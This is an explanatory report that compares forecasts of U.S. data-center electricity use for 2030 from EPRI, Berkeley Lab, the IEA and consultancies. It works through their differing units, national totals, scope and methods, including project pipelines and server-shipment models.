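# EPRI's data-center electricity forecasts compared with those of Berkeley Lab, the IEA and consultancies

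## What the forecasts measure: energy, capacity and share of national demand

Data centers are buildings that house servers, data storage and networking equipment, along with their cooling and power systems. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that U.S. data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. Forecasters expect this electricity use to at least roughly double by 2030, largely because of artificial intelligence (AI). Published forecasts for 2030 range from under 400 TWh to over 800 TWh, and some of them measure different things.

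The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, released its current scenarios in February 2026. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief on those scenarios by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that US data centers will use 380–790 TWh in 2030, or 9–17% of US electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) published a report by Smith and colleagues in June 2026. Its central estimate for 2030, the reference case, is 649 TWh (11.8% of US electricity), within a range of 521–843 TWh (9.5–15.3%). The International Energy Agency (IEA) covers the whole world, and in April 2026 it projected growth from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. EPRI starts from planned construction projects, while LBNL and the IEA start from shipments of servers and chips.

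Older figures from the same bodies still circulate, mainly EPRI's May 2024 range of 4.6–9.1% by 2030 and LBNL's December 2024 range of 6.7–12% by 2028. The 2026 figures replace both.

### Energy, load and capacity

The headline figures are for annual energy use. Utilities and developers mostly talk about power, the rate of use at a given moment, in gigawatts (GW). Converting between the two is simple if the power is an average. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year, and LBNL's 649 TWh is an average load of 74 GW.

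Power plants and lines have to cover peak load, the highest demand, which is above the average. The ratio of average load to peak load, called the load factor, is high for data centers because servers run day and night. Developers usually quote a capacity figure that is larger than either the average or the peak load. Nominal IT capacity, or nameplate capacity, is the computing load that a data center's designers planned for, excluding cooling and other overhead. Interconnection capacity is the most power that the developer asks the grid operator to supply, and it covers computing, overhead and a margin.

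The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues expect a national average of 1.36 in 2030, down from 1.45 in 2024. At 1.36, a facility uses another 36 units of electricity for cooling and power losses for every 100 units it uses for computing.

To convert energy to interconnection capacity, Smith and colleagues assume that data centers draw, on average, 50% of the power they have requested. Dividing 74 GW by 0.5 gives 148 GW. They acknowledge that the true rate is poorly documented, but put it near half because data centers need a lot of redundancy and downtime for maintenance. E3's *Load Growth Is Here to Stay, but Are Data Centers?* (2024) used a load factor of 86% to convert other forecasters' energy figures into capacity. At that rate, the same 649 TWh would need only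 86 GW, which is 62 GW less.

Energy use can also change while capacity stays the same. In one of LBNL's alternative scenarios, AI servers that answer users' queries run at heavier loads and draw more power when idle, raising total use in 2030 to 782 TWh. The installed equipment is the same as in the reference case, so the capacity requirement remains 148 GW and utilization rises to about 60%. Smith (2025) had already cautioned in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a conference talk on the earlier study, that a facility's nameplate capacity may not be directly related to its peak load and can't be used to calculate its consumption.

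LBNL's and EPRI's forecasts both have top figures of 132 GW, but these measure different things. LBNL's 2024 report had a top estimate of 580 TWh in 2028, which is an average load of 66 GW, or 132 GW of capacity at 50% utilization. EPRI's 2026 range for nominal IT capacity in 2030 is 56–132 GW. The top of that range goes with 790 TWh, over a third more energy than LBNL's estimate, and leaves out cooling. At a PUE of 1.36, running 132 GW of computing equipment at full load would take about 180 GW. *Data Center Flexibility* (2026), a presentation by the consultancy Teneo, lists the two ranges one under the other and labels LBNL's 74–132 GW as power demand, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the two forecasts agree at the top end.

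| Forecast | Annual energy | Average load | Published capacity | Kind of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL 2024, top of range for 2028 | 580 TWh | 66 GW | 132 GW | Grid capacity, at 50% utilization |
| LBNL 2026, reference case for 2030 | 649 TWh | 74 GW | 148 GW | Interconnection, at 50% utilization |
| EPRI 2026, low scenario for 2030 | 380 TWh | 43 GW | 56 GW | Nominal IT |
| EPRI 2026, high scenario for 2030 | 790 TWh | 90 GW | 132 GW | Nominal IT |

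EPRI also has a second, much lower set of gigawatt figures. Scott (2026), in the EPRI presentation *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, pairs 45 GW with the 9% share for 2030 and 94 GW with the 17% share. The consultancy Stout describes these figures as aggregate peak demand. That reading is plausible, since EPRI's energy range implies average loads of 43 and 90 GW, which would make the national load factor about 96%, a very steady load. The 94 GW and 132 GW figures for EPRI's high scenario are therefore two measures of one forecast. The lower one is more suitable for grid planning. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) warns that new data centers take several years to ramp up and that their actual peak is typically well below their announced capacity.

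### The national totals behind the percentages

Data centers' forecast share of national electricity use depends on two forecasts, one for data centers and one for the whole country. For LBNL, dividing the data-center forecast of 649 TWh by the 11.8% share gives a national total of about 5,500 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues took the national total from the 2025 long-term assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid.

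EPRI's figures imply lower national electricity demand. The total is about 4,200 TWh in its low scenario (380 TWh divided by 9%) and about 4,650 TWh in its high scenario (790 TWh divided by 17%). Part of the difference arises because more data centers raise total demand, and part comes from rounding. A published 17% could represent anything from 16.5% to 17.5%, which would put the high-scenario total between about 4,500 and 4,800 TWh.

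EPRI's forecast that total US load will grow by 2–3.6% a year, depending on the scenario, provides a rough check. LBNL's 2024 figures imply a national total of about 4,100 TWh in that year, and six years of growth at EPRI's rates would raise it to roughly 4,600–5,050 TWh. The two estimates do not quite match, perhaps because EPRI starts from a lower base, but both are well below 5,500 TWh.

Other estimates of national demand are also below NERC's total. The US Energy Information Administration put demand at 4,195 TWh in 2025 and expects 4,379 TWh in 2027, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. Reaching 5,500 TWh from the 2027 level would take growth of nearly 8% a year for three years. The consultancy McKinsey projects about 4,800 TWh for 2030, excluding line losses. NERC's total is high because it is based on utilities' forecasts.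 Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), of the consultancy Grid Strategies, found that such forecasts imply a 32% rise in national electricity use by 2030.

Smith and colleagues calculate from NERC's total that, if NERC counts data centers as LBNL does, the rest of the economy will use 926 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 24%, and data centers will account for only a third of all growth. If the utilities' forecasts include more data centers than LBNL's, part of the 926 TWh would be data-center load.

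EPRI and LBNL calculate their shares from different totals for national demand. EPRI's upper share is therefore higher than LBNL's, 17% against 15.3%, even though its upper bound in energy is lower, 790 TWh against 843 TWh. On LBNL's total of 5,500 TWh, EPRI's 9–17% falls to about 7–14%. On a total of 4,500 TWh, close to what EPRI's own shares imply, LBNL's 9.5–15.3% rises to about 12–19%, and its reference case rises from 11.8% to 14.4%. A comparison of the two forecasts should start from TWh.

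The recalculated shares are approximate because total national demand should change with the data-center load it includes, but LBNL uses the same total in all its scenarios. Letting the total vary would lower the top share from 15.3% to about 14.8%. The choice between 4,500 and 5,500 TWh as the total affects the share much more.

### Differences of scope

Cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of electricity on specialized computers, often at dedicated sites. EPRI counts it as data-center load and LBNL does not. Even with mining included, EPRI's estimate for 2024 is 177–192 TWh, no higher than LBNL's 192 TWh, so on a matching definition EPRI's figure for ordinary data centers would be somewhat lower than LBNL's. The EPRI brief by Blanford and colleagues does not report mining separately, so the two 2030 ranges cannot be made exactly comparable from the published totals. Excluding mining would lower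 EPRI's range and widen the gap between its low scenario and LBNL's lower bound of 521 TWh.

A forecast for 2028 may look low next to one for 2030 even if both follow the same growth path. LBNL's 2024 report, which Congress requested, ends in 2028, but people often compare its range of 325–580 TWh with other bodies' figures for 2030. In LBNL's new reference case, use rises 40% in those two years, from 464 TWh in 2028 to 649 TWh in 2030.

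The IEA's 950 TWh forecast is for the whole world, and its US forecast is less than half of that. *Energy demand from AI*, part of the IEA's 2025 study, projects that US data centers will use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%, which brings their total to roughly 425 TWh. Smith and colleagues read the same projection as approximately 430 TWh. The IEA's global forecast rose only slightly, from 945 TWh in the 2025 study to 950 TWh in the 2026 update. The IEA's projected share, about 3% of electricity in 2030, is also for the whole world, so it doesn't help determine whether 9% or 17% is right for the United States.

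"AI electricity" is the most loosely defined term, and the three bodies use it to mean different things. EPRI estimates that AI workloads, meaning the computing tasks themselves, account for 15–25% of data-center electricity today. Applied to its 2024 total, that is between 27 and 48 TWh. LBNL counts all the electricity that AI servers draw, whether they are busy or idle, but not the cooling they need. In its reference case, these servers use 55% of all data-center electricity in 2030, or about 357 TWh. LBNL expects a PUE of 1.136 for facilities that serve AI equipment, and adding that overhead would raise the figure to about 405 TWh, or 62% of the total.

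The IEA measures AI's electricity use by building. It counts everything inside AI-focused data centers, those with large numbers of accelerators (chips specialized for AI work), including cooling and conventional servers, but excludes AI servers in ordinary data centers. It expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, reaching about 465 TWh, or 49% of the 950 TWh used by all data centers worldwide. EPRI's 15–25% and LBNL's 55% therefore can't be combined to calculate a growth rate, and the IEA's 49% is not a lower estimate of what LBNL measured.

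*AI may need the power equivalent of 50 large nuclear plants* (Behr, 2025) reported an EPRI analysis that put AI's peak power demand in the United States at up to 50 GW by 2030. A constant 50 GW load would use 438 TWh in a year. AI would use less than that because no load stays at its peak all year, but calculating how much less requires a load factor, which the 50 GW figure does not include.

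## How EPRI builds its range from planned projects

EPRI has published three sets of scenarios since 2024. The first two, from May and October 2024, apply growth rates to an estimate of current electricity use. For the third, in February 2026, EPRI instead counted the data centers that companies are building or planning, and assumed that only some will be running by 2030.

### The growth rates of 2024

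EPRI's May 2024 white paper starts from data-center electricity use of about 152 TWh in 2023, roughly 4% of the US total, and projects it to 2030 at four constant growth rates. At the highest rate, 15% a year, use reaches 404 TWh in 2030, 2.66 times the 2023 level.

| May 2024 scenario | Growth per year | Origin of the rate | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | Statista projection of the industry's financial growth, from before ChatGPT | 196 TWh | 4.6% |
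| Moderate | 5% | Expert assessment for EPRI | 214 TWh | 5.0% |
| High | 10% | McKinsey estimate and a second expert assessment, summer 2023 | 296 TWh | 6.8% |
| Higher | 15% | Expert assessment, with rapid AI growth and limited efficiency gains | 404 TWh | 9.1% |

To calculate the shares, EPRI assumed that all other electricity demand would grow by 1% a year. The published figures imply that this other demand was about 3,760 TWh in 2023 and would reach 4,035 TWh in 2030. Adding 404 TWh for data centers brings the national total to about 4,440 TWh, of which data centers would use 9.1%.

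The rates were weak evidence even at the time. The lowest describes financial growth, which may not match growth in electricity use. The other three are based largely on expert opinion. EPRI's survey of its sources dates from November 2023, before most of the recent surge in AI spending.

EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (October 2024) has three scenarios, in which data-center electricity use grows by 6%, 12% and 18% a year. EPRI based these rates on recent growth in electricity use and how much that growth might slow. In the High scenario, the rapid growth of recent years continues to 2030, while in the Low scenario, demand for AI levels off or efficiency improves sharply. Starting from about 160 TWh, or 4% of national demand, the three rates give roughly 240, 350 and 510 TWh in 2030. Data centers would then use 5–11% of US electricity.

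EPRI stressed in October 2024 that it had not used developers' applications to utilities, because projections based on them would probably be upper bounds. In February 2026 it based its scenarios on planned projects, but discounted them.

### The projects counted in 2026

EPRI's current method starts with state-level data on data-center capacity that is operating, under construction or announced by developers. EPRI divides the unbuilt projects into those in advanced planning and those in early planning. In each scenario, EPRI assumes that a certain share of each group will be operating by 2030.

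| February 2026 scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Nominal IT capacity | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 56 GW | 380 TWh | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | Not in EPRI's brief | About 575 TWh (implied) | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 132 GW | 790 TWh | 17% |

The Medium figure of 575 TWh is calculated from the 13% share, assuming that the rest of the economy uses about 3,850 TWh, as the Low and High figures both imply.

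Blanford and colleagues put nominal capacity in 2024 at 35–44 GW, so the Low scenario adds 12–21 GW by 2030 and the High scenario adds 88–97 GW. Unless many existing sites close, at least 55 GW of the 76 GW difference between the scenarios must come from projects still in planning. This is because the Low scenario already includes most of the capacity under construction, so the under-construction capacity it leaves out must be less than the 12–21 GW it adds.

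Working from planned projects also changes EPRI's estimates for individual states. In 2024 EPRI estimated national growth and then divided it among the states, mostly to those that already had data centers. The 2026 data show new capacity in Ohio, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Louisiana, which have had little until now. In Virginia, the brief projects that data centers' share of electricity use will rise from about a quarter today to 39–57% in 2030, while EPRI's FAQ gives 41–59%. The May 2024 scenarios put the 2030 share at 29–46%.

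### What EPRI's 60% increase refers to

Both ends of EPRI's range have nearly doubled since its May 2024 scenarios, the low end from 196 to 380 TWh and the high end from 404 to 790 TWh. EPRI describes its new projections as about 60% higher than those of 2024, but that figure does not match the increase from the May scenarios.

The October 2024 scenarios fit much better. The new Low figure is 58% above October's 240 TWh and the new High is 55% above October's 510 TWh, which is close enough given that the October totals are approximate. A chart in Scott's presentation also compares the new scenarios with Low, Medium and High scenarios labeled "EPRI (2024)", and only the October paper uses those three names. The October scenarios are also the fairer comparison because they and the new scenarios include cryptocurrency mining, which the May paper left out.

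EPRI's own descriptions don't make clear which earlier scenarios the new estimates are compared with. The abstract of *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) mentions only "prior EPRI scenarios". Press coverage can point readers to the wrong paper. For example, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) compares the new estimates with what EPRI anticipated "two years ago". Adding 60% to the May figures gives 314–646 TWh, well below the actual range.

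EPRI attributes the increase to a surge in construction and announcements over the preceding 18 months. But it also changed its method over the same period, so some of the increase may come from that change.

### From capacity to energy

To convert nominal capacity into annual electricity use, EPRI has to allow for ramp-up (the years it takes to fill a new data center with servers), for servers that run below full power, and for overhead.

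EPRI's brief and FAQ discuss these factors but do not give the values used for the 2030 figures. Stover and Patria (2026), who are preparing a forecast for the mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM at the consultancy Charles River Associates, cite EPRI's website for a typical PUE of 1.32 at non-AI data centers. Readers can work out the combined effect of ramp-up and server load from EPRI's totals.

Average load is 77% of nominal capacity in the Low scenario (43 GW of 56 GW) and 68% in the High scenario (90 GW of 132 GW). Dividing these ratios by 1.32 to remove overhead implies that computing equipment draws 59% of its rated power in the Low scenario and 52% in the High. AI data centers have less overhead, and at the PUE of 1.1 that Stover and Patria assume for them, the figures would be 70% and 62%. The ratio is probably lower in the High scenario because more of the capacity is new and still filling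 up.

The same calculation for 2024 gives a lower ratio, between 46% and 63%, because data centers had an average load of 20–22 GW on 35–44 GW of capacity. EPRI therefore expects them to use a larger share of their capacity in 2030 than in 2024, even in the High scenario, where at least two-thirds of the capacity is less than six years old. If the ratio stayed at 55%, the High scenario would be about 636 TWh instead of 790, and the Low about 270 instead of 380.

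Evidence from Virginia gives some reason for caution about the higher ratios. EPRI noted in October 2024 that electricity use often lags behind fast-growing capacity. In the utility Dominion's territory, data centers had about 5 GW of nominal capacity in 2023, but their metered peak was 3.1 GW. EPRI also estimated that new data-center load in the state averaged roughly 60% of its peak.

There are reasons to expect fuller use by 2030, however. AI clusters are so expensive that their owners are unlikely to leave them idle, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study with the research group Epoch AI. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that giant data centers will probably use 50–80% of their power capacity. EPRI's ratios fall within that range with or without the overhead.

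### A separate estimate for AI

*Scaling Intelligence* also has a separate forecast for AI that does not rely on counting construction projects. It estimates that U.S. AI data centers had 5 GW of power capacity in 2025 and could have more than 50 GW by 2030. These figures are peak demand including cooling, so they are not a subset of the 56–132 GW of nominal IT capacity in the 2026 scenarios.

The researchers first estimated AI capacity worldwide. Data centers had an average load of 47 GW in 2024, and AI accounted for about 15% of that, or 7 GW. At 70% utilization, that load requires 10 GW of capacity. A count of chips gave a similar figure. The Nvidia and Google chips in use by mid-2024 were equivalent to about 4 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, which at roughly 1,500 watts each, including the equipment around them, come to 6 GW. That would have grown to about 9 GW by 2025. The researchers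 used 10 GW and assigned half of it to the United States.

It then projected growth in four ways:

- The power needs of installed Nvidia chips have been growing by about 64% a year, which would bring US capacity to 60 GW in 2030.
- An aggressive expansion of chip production, at 70% a year, would bring it to 70 GW.
- If the largest cloud companies keep raising their capital spending by 40% a year, the result is 50 GW.
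- If their spending grows by only 5% a year, it is 30 GW.

The 50% US share is a weak assumption, because the same study cites a dataset of AI supercomputers in which the United States has 75% of the computing power. Using 75% would raise the range from 30–70 GW to 45–105 GW. Spending has also grown faster than either assumption. Spencer and Singh, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's 2026 update, report that leading AI and cloud companies have announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026.

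Converting the estimate to energy allows a rough check on the 2026 scenarios. At the 70% utilization the study uses for its starting figure, 50 GW of AI capacity would consume about 307 TWh a year. EPRI's current figures imply that data centers use 133–163 TWh for everything other than AI. If that stayed constant, the total in 2030 would be 440–470 TWh, between the Low and Medium scenarios. The study's top figure of 70 GW would bring the total to 562–592 TWh, close to the Medium scenario. Reaching 790 TWh would require a larger US share of AI capacity, much faster growth in AI, or substantial growth in ordinary computing.

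### Whether planned projects are a reliable guide

Spencer and Singh argue that project pipelines alone do not reliably indicate future demand, because only a limited and uncertain share of the projects may be built. Their main example is Texas, where large electricity users, mostly data centers, must apply to the grid operator ERCOT for a connection. Requests totaled 63 GW in December 2024, 130 GW in April 2025 and over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand, from all users together, is 85 GW.

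The objection rules out forecasts that simply add up requests, which EPRI does not do. Its High scenario for the entire country is 132 GW of computing capacity, far less than the Texas queue alone. Requests in Texas more than tripled in 13 months, while EPRI's range rose by about 60% in 16 months. EPRI treats announced capacity only as a "pipeline indicator". An October 2026 entry in *DCFlex Deliverables*, a list of recent EPRI publications, describes a framework for turning connection requests into regional forecasts. The framework is based on the premise that requested capacity alone is unreliable.

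Berkeley Lab (2026) lists four factors that forecasters use to adjust requests for large connections: the probability that a project will come online, its likely delay, how much of the requested power it will use and how long it will take to reach full capacity. EPRI's percentages for each stage cover the probability and, because of the 2030 deadline, part of the delay. EPRI accounts for the other two factors when it converts capacity to energy, where its choices are harder to check.

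The percentages are assumptions. Neither the brief nor the FAQ supports them with past completion rates for projects at each stage, and EPRI doesn't assign probabilities to the three scenarios. Thomas Wilson, one of the study's authors, told Marshall there is "a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed". Outside evidence supports some of the percentages better than others.

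The Medium and High scenarios count all projects under construction, which is reasonable but a little generous. Marshall cites the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may be delayed or never built because of limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment. A project that opens a year or two late would still be running by 2030, so only cancellations and very long delays would lower EPRI's figures.

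EPRI's range of 0–30% for projects in early planning seems sensible, because long waits for equipment and grid connections support a heavy discount. Spencer and Singh report that transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines around five, and grid connections as long as five to ten years in many places. A project still in early planning in February 2026 could easily miss 2030 even if its developer had the money and the customers.

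**Advanced planning.** The assumed share runs from 25% to 100%, and the evidence does little to narrow that range. Uptime Institute found that 51% of the giant projects proposed in 2021–2024 look set to be dropped or scaled back. That leaves 49% on course, about halfway between the Low and Medium assumptions. But this figure covers proposals in general, not just those in advanced planning, and scaled-back projects would still use electricity. It makes the High scenario's 100% look optimistic but doesn't rule it out.

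The High scenario also requires enough equipment to fill the buildings, an average of 15–16 GW of new computing capacity a year between 2024 and 2030. Spencer and Singh cite analysts' estimates that the supply of memory chips can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. If all the new US capacity were for AI, the country would need around 60% of that maximum every year. This is possible given the current US share of AI computing, although it leaves little room for delays. Stover and Patria account for such limits by capping national demand at what the supply of power, chips and materials allows, but EPRI's brief describes no similar cap.

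A count of planned projects can also be too low because it misses projects that developers have not yet announced. EPRI wrote in 2024 that a large data center can come online in one to two years, so a site announced in 2028 could be operating by 2030 if it had power. EPRI argues that development timelines and hardware makers' three-to-five-year production plans make today's announcements informative up to 2030. Its scenarios stop in 2030 because it expects later growth to depend mostly on future announcements.

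## How Berkeley Lab and the IEA count servers and chips

LBNL and the IEA estimate electricity use from the equipment inside data centers. They take market researchers' counts of the servers delivered each year, work out how many are still running and multiply by the power each one draws. The IEA adopted this method from LBNL, which has developed it over two decades. Their current US estimates for 2030 still differ, at 649 TWh from LBNL and 426 TWh from the IEA.

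### From shipments to electricity use

Smith and colleagues set out LBNL's calculation in four steps:

1. Installed base = last year's installed base + this year's shipments − this year's retirements. Servers retire after a fixed service life, so with a five-year life, the retirements of 2030 equal the shipments of 2025.
2. Average power of an AI server = (utilization × operating power) + ((1 − utilization) × idle power). Utilization is roughly the share of the year that the server spends working. Operating power is a fixed fraction of rated power, the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet.
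3. Electricity for computing equipment = installed base × average power × 8,760 hours, added up over all types of equipment.
4. Total electricity = electricity for computing equipment × PUE.

The formula for conventional servers is the same, except that it uses their maximum measured power instead of operating power. Storage and networking equipment are counted separately. The main shipment data come from the market research firm IDC. A second firm, Omdia, supplies data on the mix of server models and a cross-check on chip numbers.

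### One AI server, worked through

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW). LBNL and Brookhaven National Laboratory measured one during training (building an AI model from data), combined the results with public test data, and found that such servers averaged about three-quarters of their rated power. In LBNL's December 2024 report, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues use 70%, or 7.14 kW, as the operating power to allow for lighter work. They put idle power at 20% of the rating, or 2.04 kW.

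Most AI servers do inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). LBNL's reference case assumes 20% utilization for inference in 2030, so the server averages 3.06 kW (0.2 × 7.14 + 0.8 × 2.04). The table shows the effect of raising idle power, utilization or both to 30%. The last column includes cooling and power losses, using LBNL's PUE of 1.136 for AI facilities.

| Idle power (share of rating) | Inference utilization | Average power | Electricity per year |
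|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 3.06 kW | 30.5 MWh |
| 20% | 30% | 3.57 kW | 35.5 MWh |
| 30% | 20% | 3.88 kW | 38.6 MWh |
| 30% | 30% | 4.28 kW | 42.6 MWh |

Together the two changes add 40% without any new equipment. Idle power has the larger effect because the server is idle most of the time. A training server, which LBNL assumes is 80% utilized, averages 6.12 kW and is much less sensitive to idle power. LBNL expects inference to account for about 80% of AI servers' power draw in 2030, and with that mix the two changes raise the average by 28%.

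LBNL has little evidence for these inputs. The Brookhaven server drew about 18% of its rating when idle, and a hardware architect at a major chipmaker confirmed LBNL's figure of 20%. Other industry experts told LBNL that the figure could reach 50% in commercial data centers, where operators keep servers in a more active state so that they respond quickly. At 50%, the server in the example would average 5.5 kW, 80% more than in the reference case. LBNL's highest scenario uses 30%. For inference utilization, LBNL has experts' opinions but no measurements it can verify.

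### LBNL's forecasts of 2024 and 2026

The December 2024 report estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023. For 2028 it gave a range of 325–580 TWh, with no central estimate. The low end combined the lowest values for chip shipments, operating power, utilization and cooling, and the high end combined the highest. For chip shipments, Berkeley Lab used an IDC forecast from 2023 as the lower bound and a much higher one from 2024 as the upper bound.

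The June 2026 update's figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is close to the middle of that range, but the inputs behind it have changed a great deal:

- **Chip numbers.** IDC has cut its forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while raising its revenue forecasts. It now expects buyers to take fewer chips, each more expensive and more powerful. LBNL's data still show shipments growing from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.
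- **Custom chips.** The 2024 report counted only graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common accelerators. The update adds custom AI chips, which companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for their own use. They made up 27% of accelerator shipments in 2024.
- **Inference utilization.** LBNL cut this from a constant 40% to a path that reaches only 20% in 2030. Operators have to install enough servers for the busiest hours, which leaves many idle at other times. For the H100 server above, the change lowers average power from 4.08 to 3.06 kW.
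- **Service life.** AI servers now last five years in the reference case. The 2024 report gave them the same life as conventional servers, which had reached 5.7 years by 2023.
- **Total servers.** IDC's forecast for shipments of all servers in 2028 is 20% higher than the one LBNL used in 2024.

Counting chips is difficult because a new generation can contain twice as much silicon as the last. IDC therefore forecasts high-end GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's current B300, and LBNL assigns each unit roughly the B300's power. If future chips are larger, fewer will ship, but the total power estimate should still hold as long as power rises with the amount of silicon.

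### How much each assumption matters

Smith and colleagues changed one assumption at a time to produce four alternative scenarios for 2030, then combined the extremes.

| Scenario | Use in 2030 | Difference from reference case |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| Four-year life for AI chips | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| Reference case | 649 TWh | |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
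| Higher idle power and utilization for inference | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| All low values combined | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| All high values combined | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

Shortening the chips' life by a fifth lowers total electricity use by only 9%. Shipments are growing, so the oldest servers are a small part of the stock, and they draw less power than new ones. LBNL keeps shipments the same in this scenario because it assumes buyers already allow for how long chips last. Some reports put the service life of heavily used chips at one to three years, while Google has said its eight-year-old chips are still fully used.

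The combined range is a stress test, and LBNL considers it unlikely that all the assumptions would reach their extremes at once. No scenario has more GPUs than IDC forecast in late 2025, although a larger supply could matter more than some of the possibilities the range includes. The top figure of 843 TWh comes mainly from running the same GPUs harder, so more GPUs could push electricity use above the reference case, or even above the range, without any change in how operators run them.

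### The IEA's model and its four cases

The IEA uses the same steps for the whole world. According to Spencer and Singh, its main input is IDC's shipment projections for 2019–2028, which it checks against Omdia and other sources. The IEA takes service life, idle power and utilization from LBNL's 2024 report, divides equipment among regions mainly using IDC's regional data, and applies a PUE for each region and type of data center.

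The IEA's central projection, the Base Case, has barely changed since its 2025 study. The data tables of the April 2026 update still show 945 TWh worldwide in 2030, which the IEA rounds to 950. In the same tables, US use rises from 183 TWh in 2024 to 224 TWh in 2025 and 426 TWh in 2030.

The IEA had reasons to raise the forecast, since technology companies' spending and the number of planned projects had both jumped. It held the forecast because of limits on how fast companies can build:

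- **Memory chips.** AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation.
- **Grid equipment and connections.** The long waits that weigh on EPRI's planned projects also limit how quickly new servers can start running.
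- **Financing.** The Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers from 2026 to 2030. That is more than AI companies can pay for themselves, so construction depends on lenders and shareholders, who became more cautious in late 2025.

The IEA has three other cases. Lift-Off assumes that AI is adopted faster and the bottlenecks ease sooner. High Efficiency has the same demand for digital services as the Base Case but more efficient software and equipment. Headwinds assumes slower adoption, weaker investment and local delays.

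| IEA case, April 2026 | World use in 2030 | Difference from Base Case |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | +7% |
| Base | 945 TWh | |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | −8% |
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | −12% |

The IEA's update leaves the Base Case unchanged but makes a large cut to the highest scenario, the Lift-Off Case. In the 2025 study, electricity use in that scenario tripled by 2030, which implies about 1,250 TWh. The update lowers that to 1,008 TWh because the IEA now thinks rapid growth before 2030 is less likely. It sees more room for growth after 2030, once the bottlenecks ease.

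The IEA publishes US figures only for the Base Case. If US use rose by the same 7% in Lift-Off, it would reach about 454 TWh, well below LBNL's lowest figure of 521 TWh, so the two US ranges probably don't overlap.

### Why the US figures differ by 223 TWh

Smith and colleagues compare their forecast with the IEA's 2025 figure of about 430 TWh. They note that the methods are broadly consistent and say the gap shows how sensitive forecasts are to assumptions about server and chip shipments. They do not break the gap down by cause, but the published figures are enough to do part of this.

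LBNL's growth rate of 22% for 2025 implies electricity use of about 234 TWh that year, only 10 TWh above the IEA's estimate. Almost all of the gap between their forecasts comes from the growth they expect after 2025, which is about 23% a year in LBNL's reference case and 14% a year in the IEA's Base Case.

**Overhead explains about a fifth to a quarter of the gap.** LBNL's average PUE for 2030 is 1.36, and the IEA's for the United States is 1.23. Without overhead, computing equipment uses 477 TWh in LBNL's forecast and 345 TWh in the IEA's. The difference in PUE accounts for 43–60 TWh of the gap, depending on which forecast's equipment electricity we multiply it by. The other 163–180 TWh comes from the difference in equipment electricity. LBNL is therefore right that shipments are the likely main cause, but overhead also contributes.

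**The age of the data may explain the difference, but this is unproven.** LBNL used IDC data available in November 2025, while the IDC projections that the IEA cites date from 2024. The IEA's US figure stayed almost the same in the 2026 update, for which the IEA also had Omdia's 2026 data. If old data were the whole explanation, that figure should have moved toward LBNL's. Expected growth in chip shipments is also similar, at about 18% a year from 2024 in LBNL's data and 17% a year from 2025 in the IEA's. This suggests that the forecasts differ more in the number of chips they place in the United States, or in the power of each chip, than in how fast shipments grow.

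The choice of data supplier does not clearly explain the gap either. Omdia forecasts many more custom chips than IDC does, although it may be counting some that are not for AI. Relying more on Omdia would, if anything, have raised the IEA's figure.

**LBNL counts every custom AI chip as being in the United States.** IDC's US forecast for these chips is the same as its global total, and LBNL found no data to correct it. Some of the chips are certainly elsewhere, since Google rents out its own in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. In the sensitivity cases, adding 15% more custom chips raises electricity use by 15 TWh, so all of them together account for roughly 100 TWh. If half were abroad, LBNL's forecast would fall by about 50 TWh, which would close less than a quarter of the gap.

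**LBNL does not model limits on supply chains or grid power.** Some limits on chip production enter its forecast indirectly, because IDC's analysts consider factory capacity and memory production. The forecast leaves out grid limits, so it counts a delivered server as running even if its owner is still waiting for a power connection. The IEA includes both kinds of limit in its Base Case but does not publish how much they lower the result.

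A rough calculation shows how much these limits could matter. In LBNL's reference case, AI servers have an average load of 41 GW in 2030. Under LBNL's assumptions they draw about 36% of their rated power on average, so their combined rating is about 113 GW. If servers last five years, US data centers would have to install about 23 GW of AI servers a year, or 16 GW if measured by operating power. The IEA expects the whole world to add around 20 GW a year by 2030. The 16 GW figure is about 80% of that, and the 23 GW figure exceeds it. Either manufacturers will deliver many more AI servers than the IEA expects, or LBNL's US forecast is too high.

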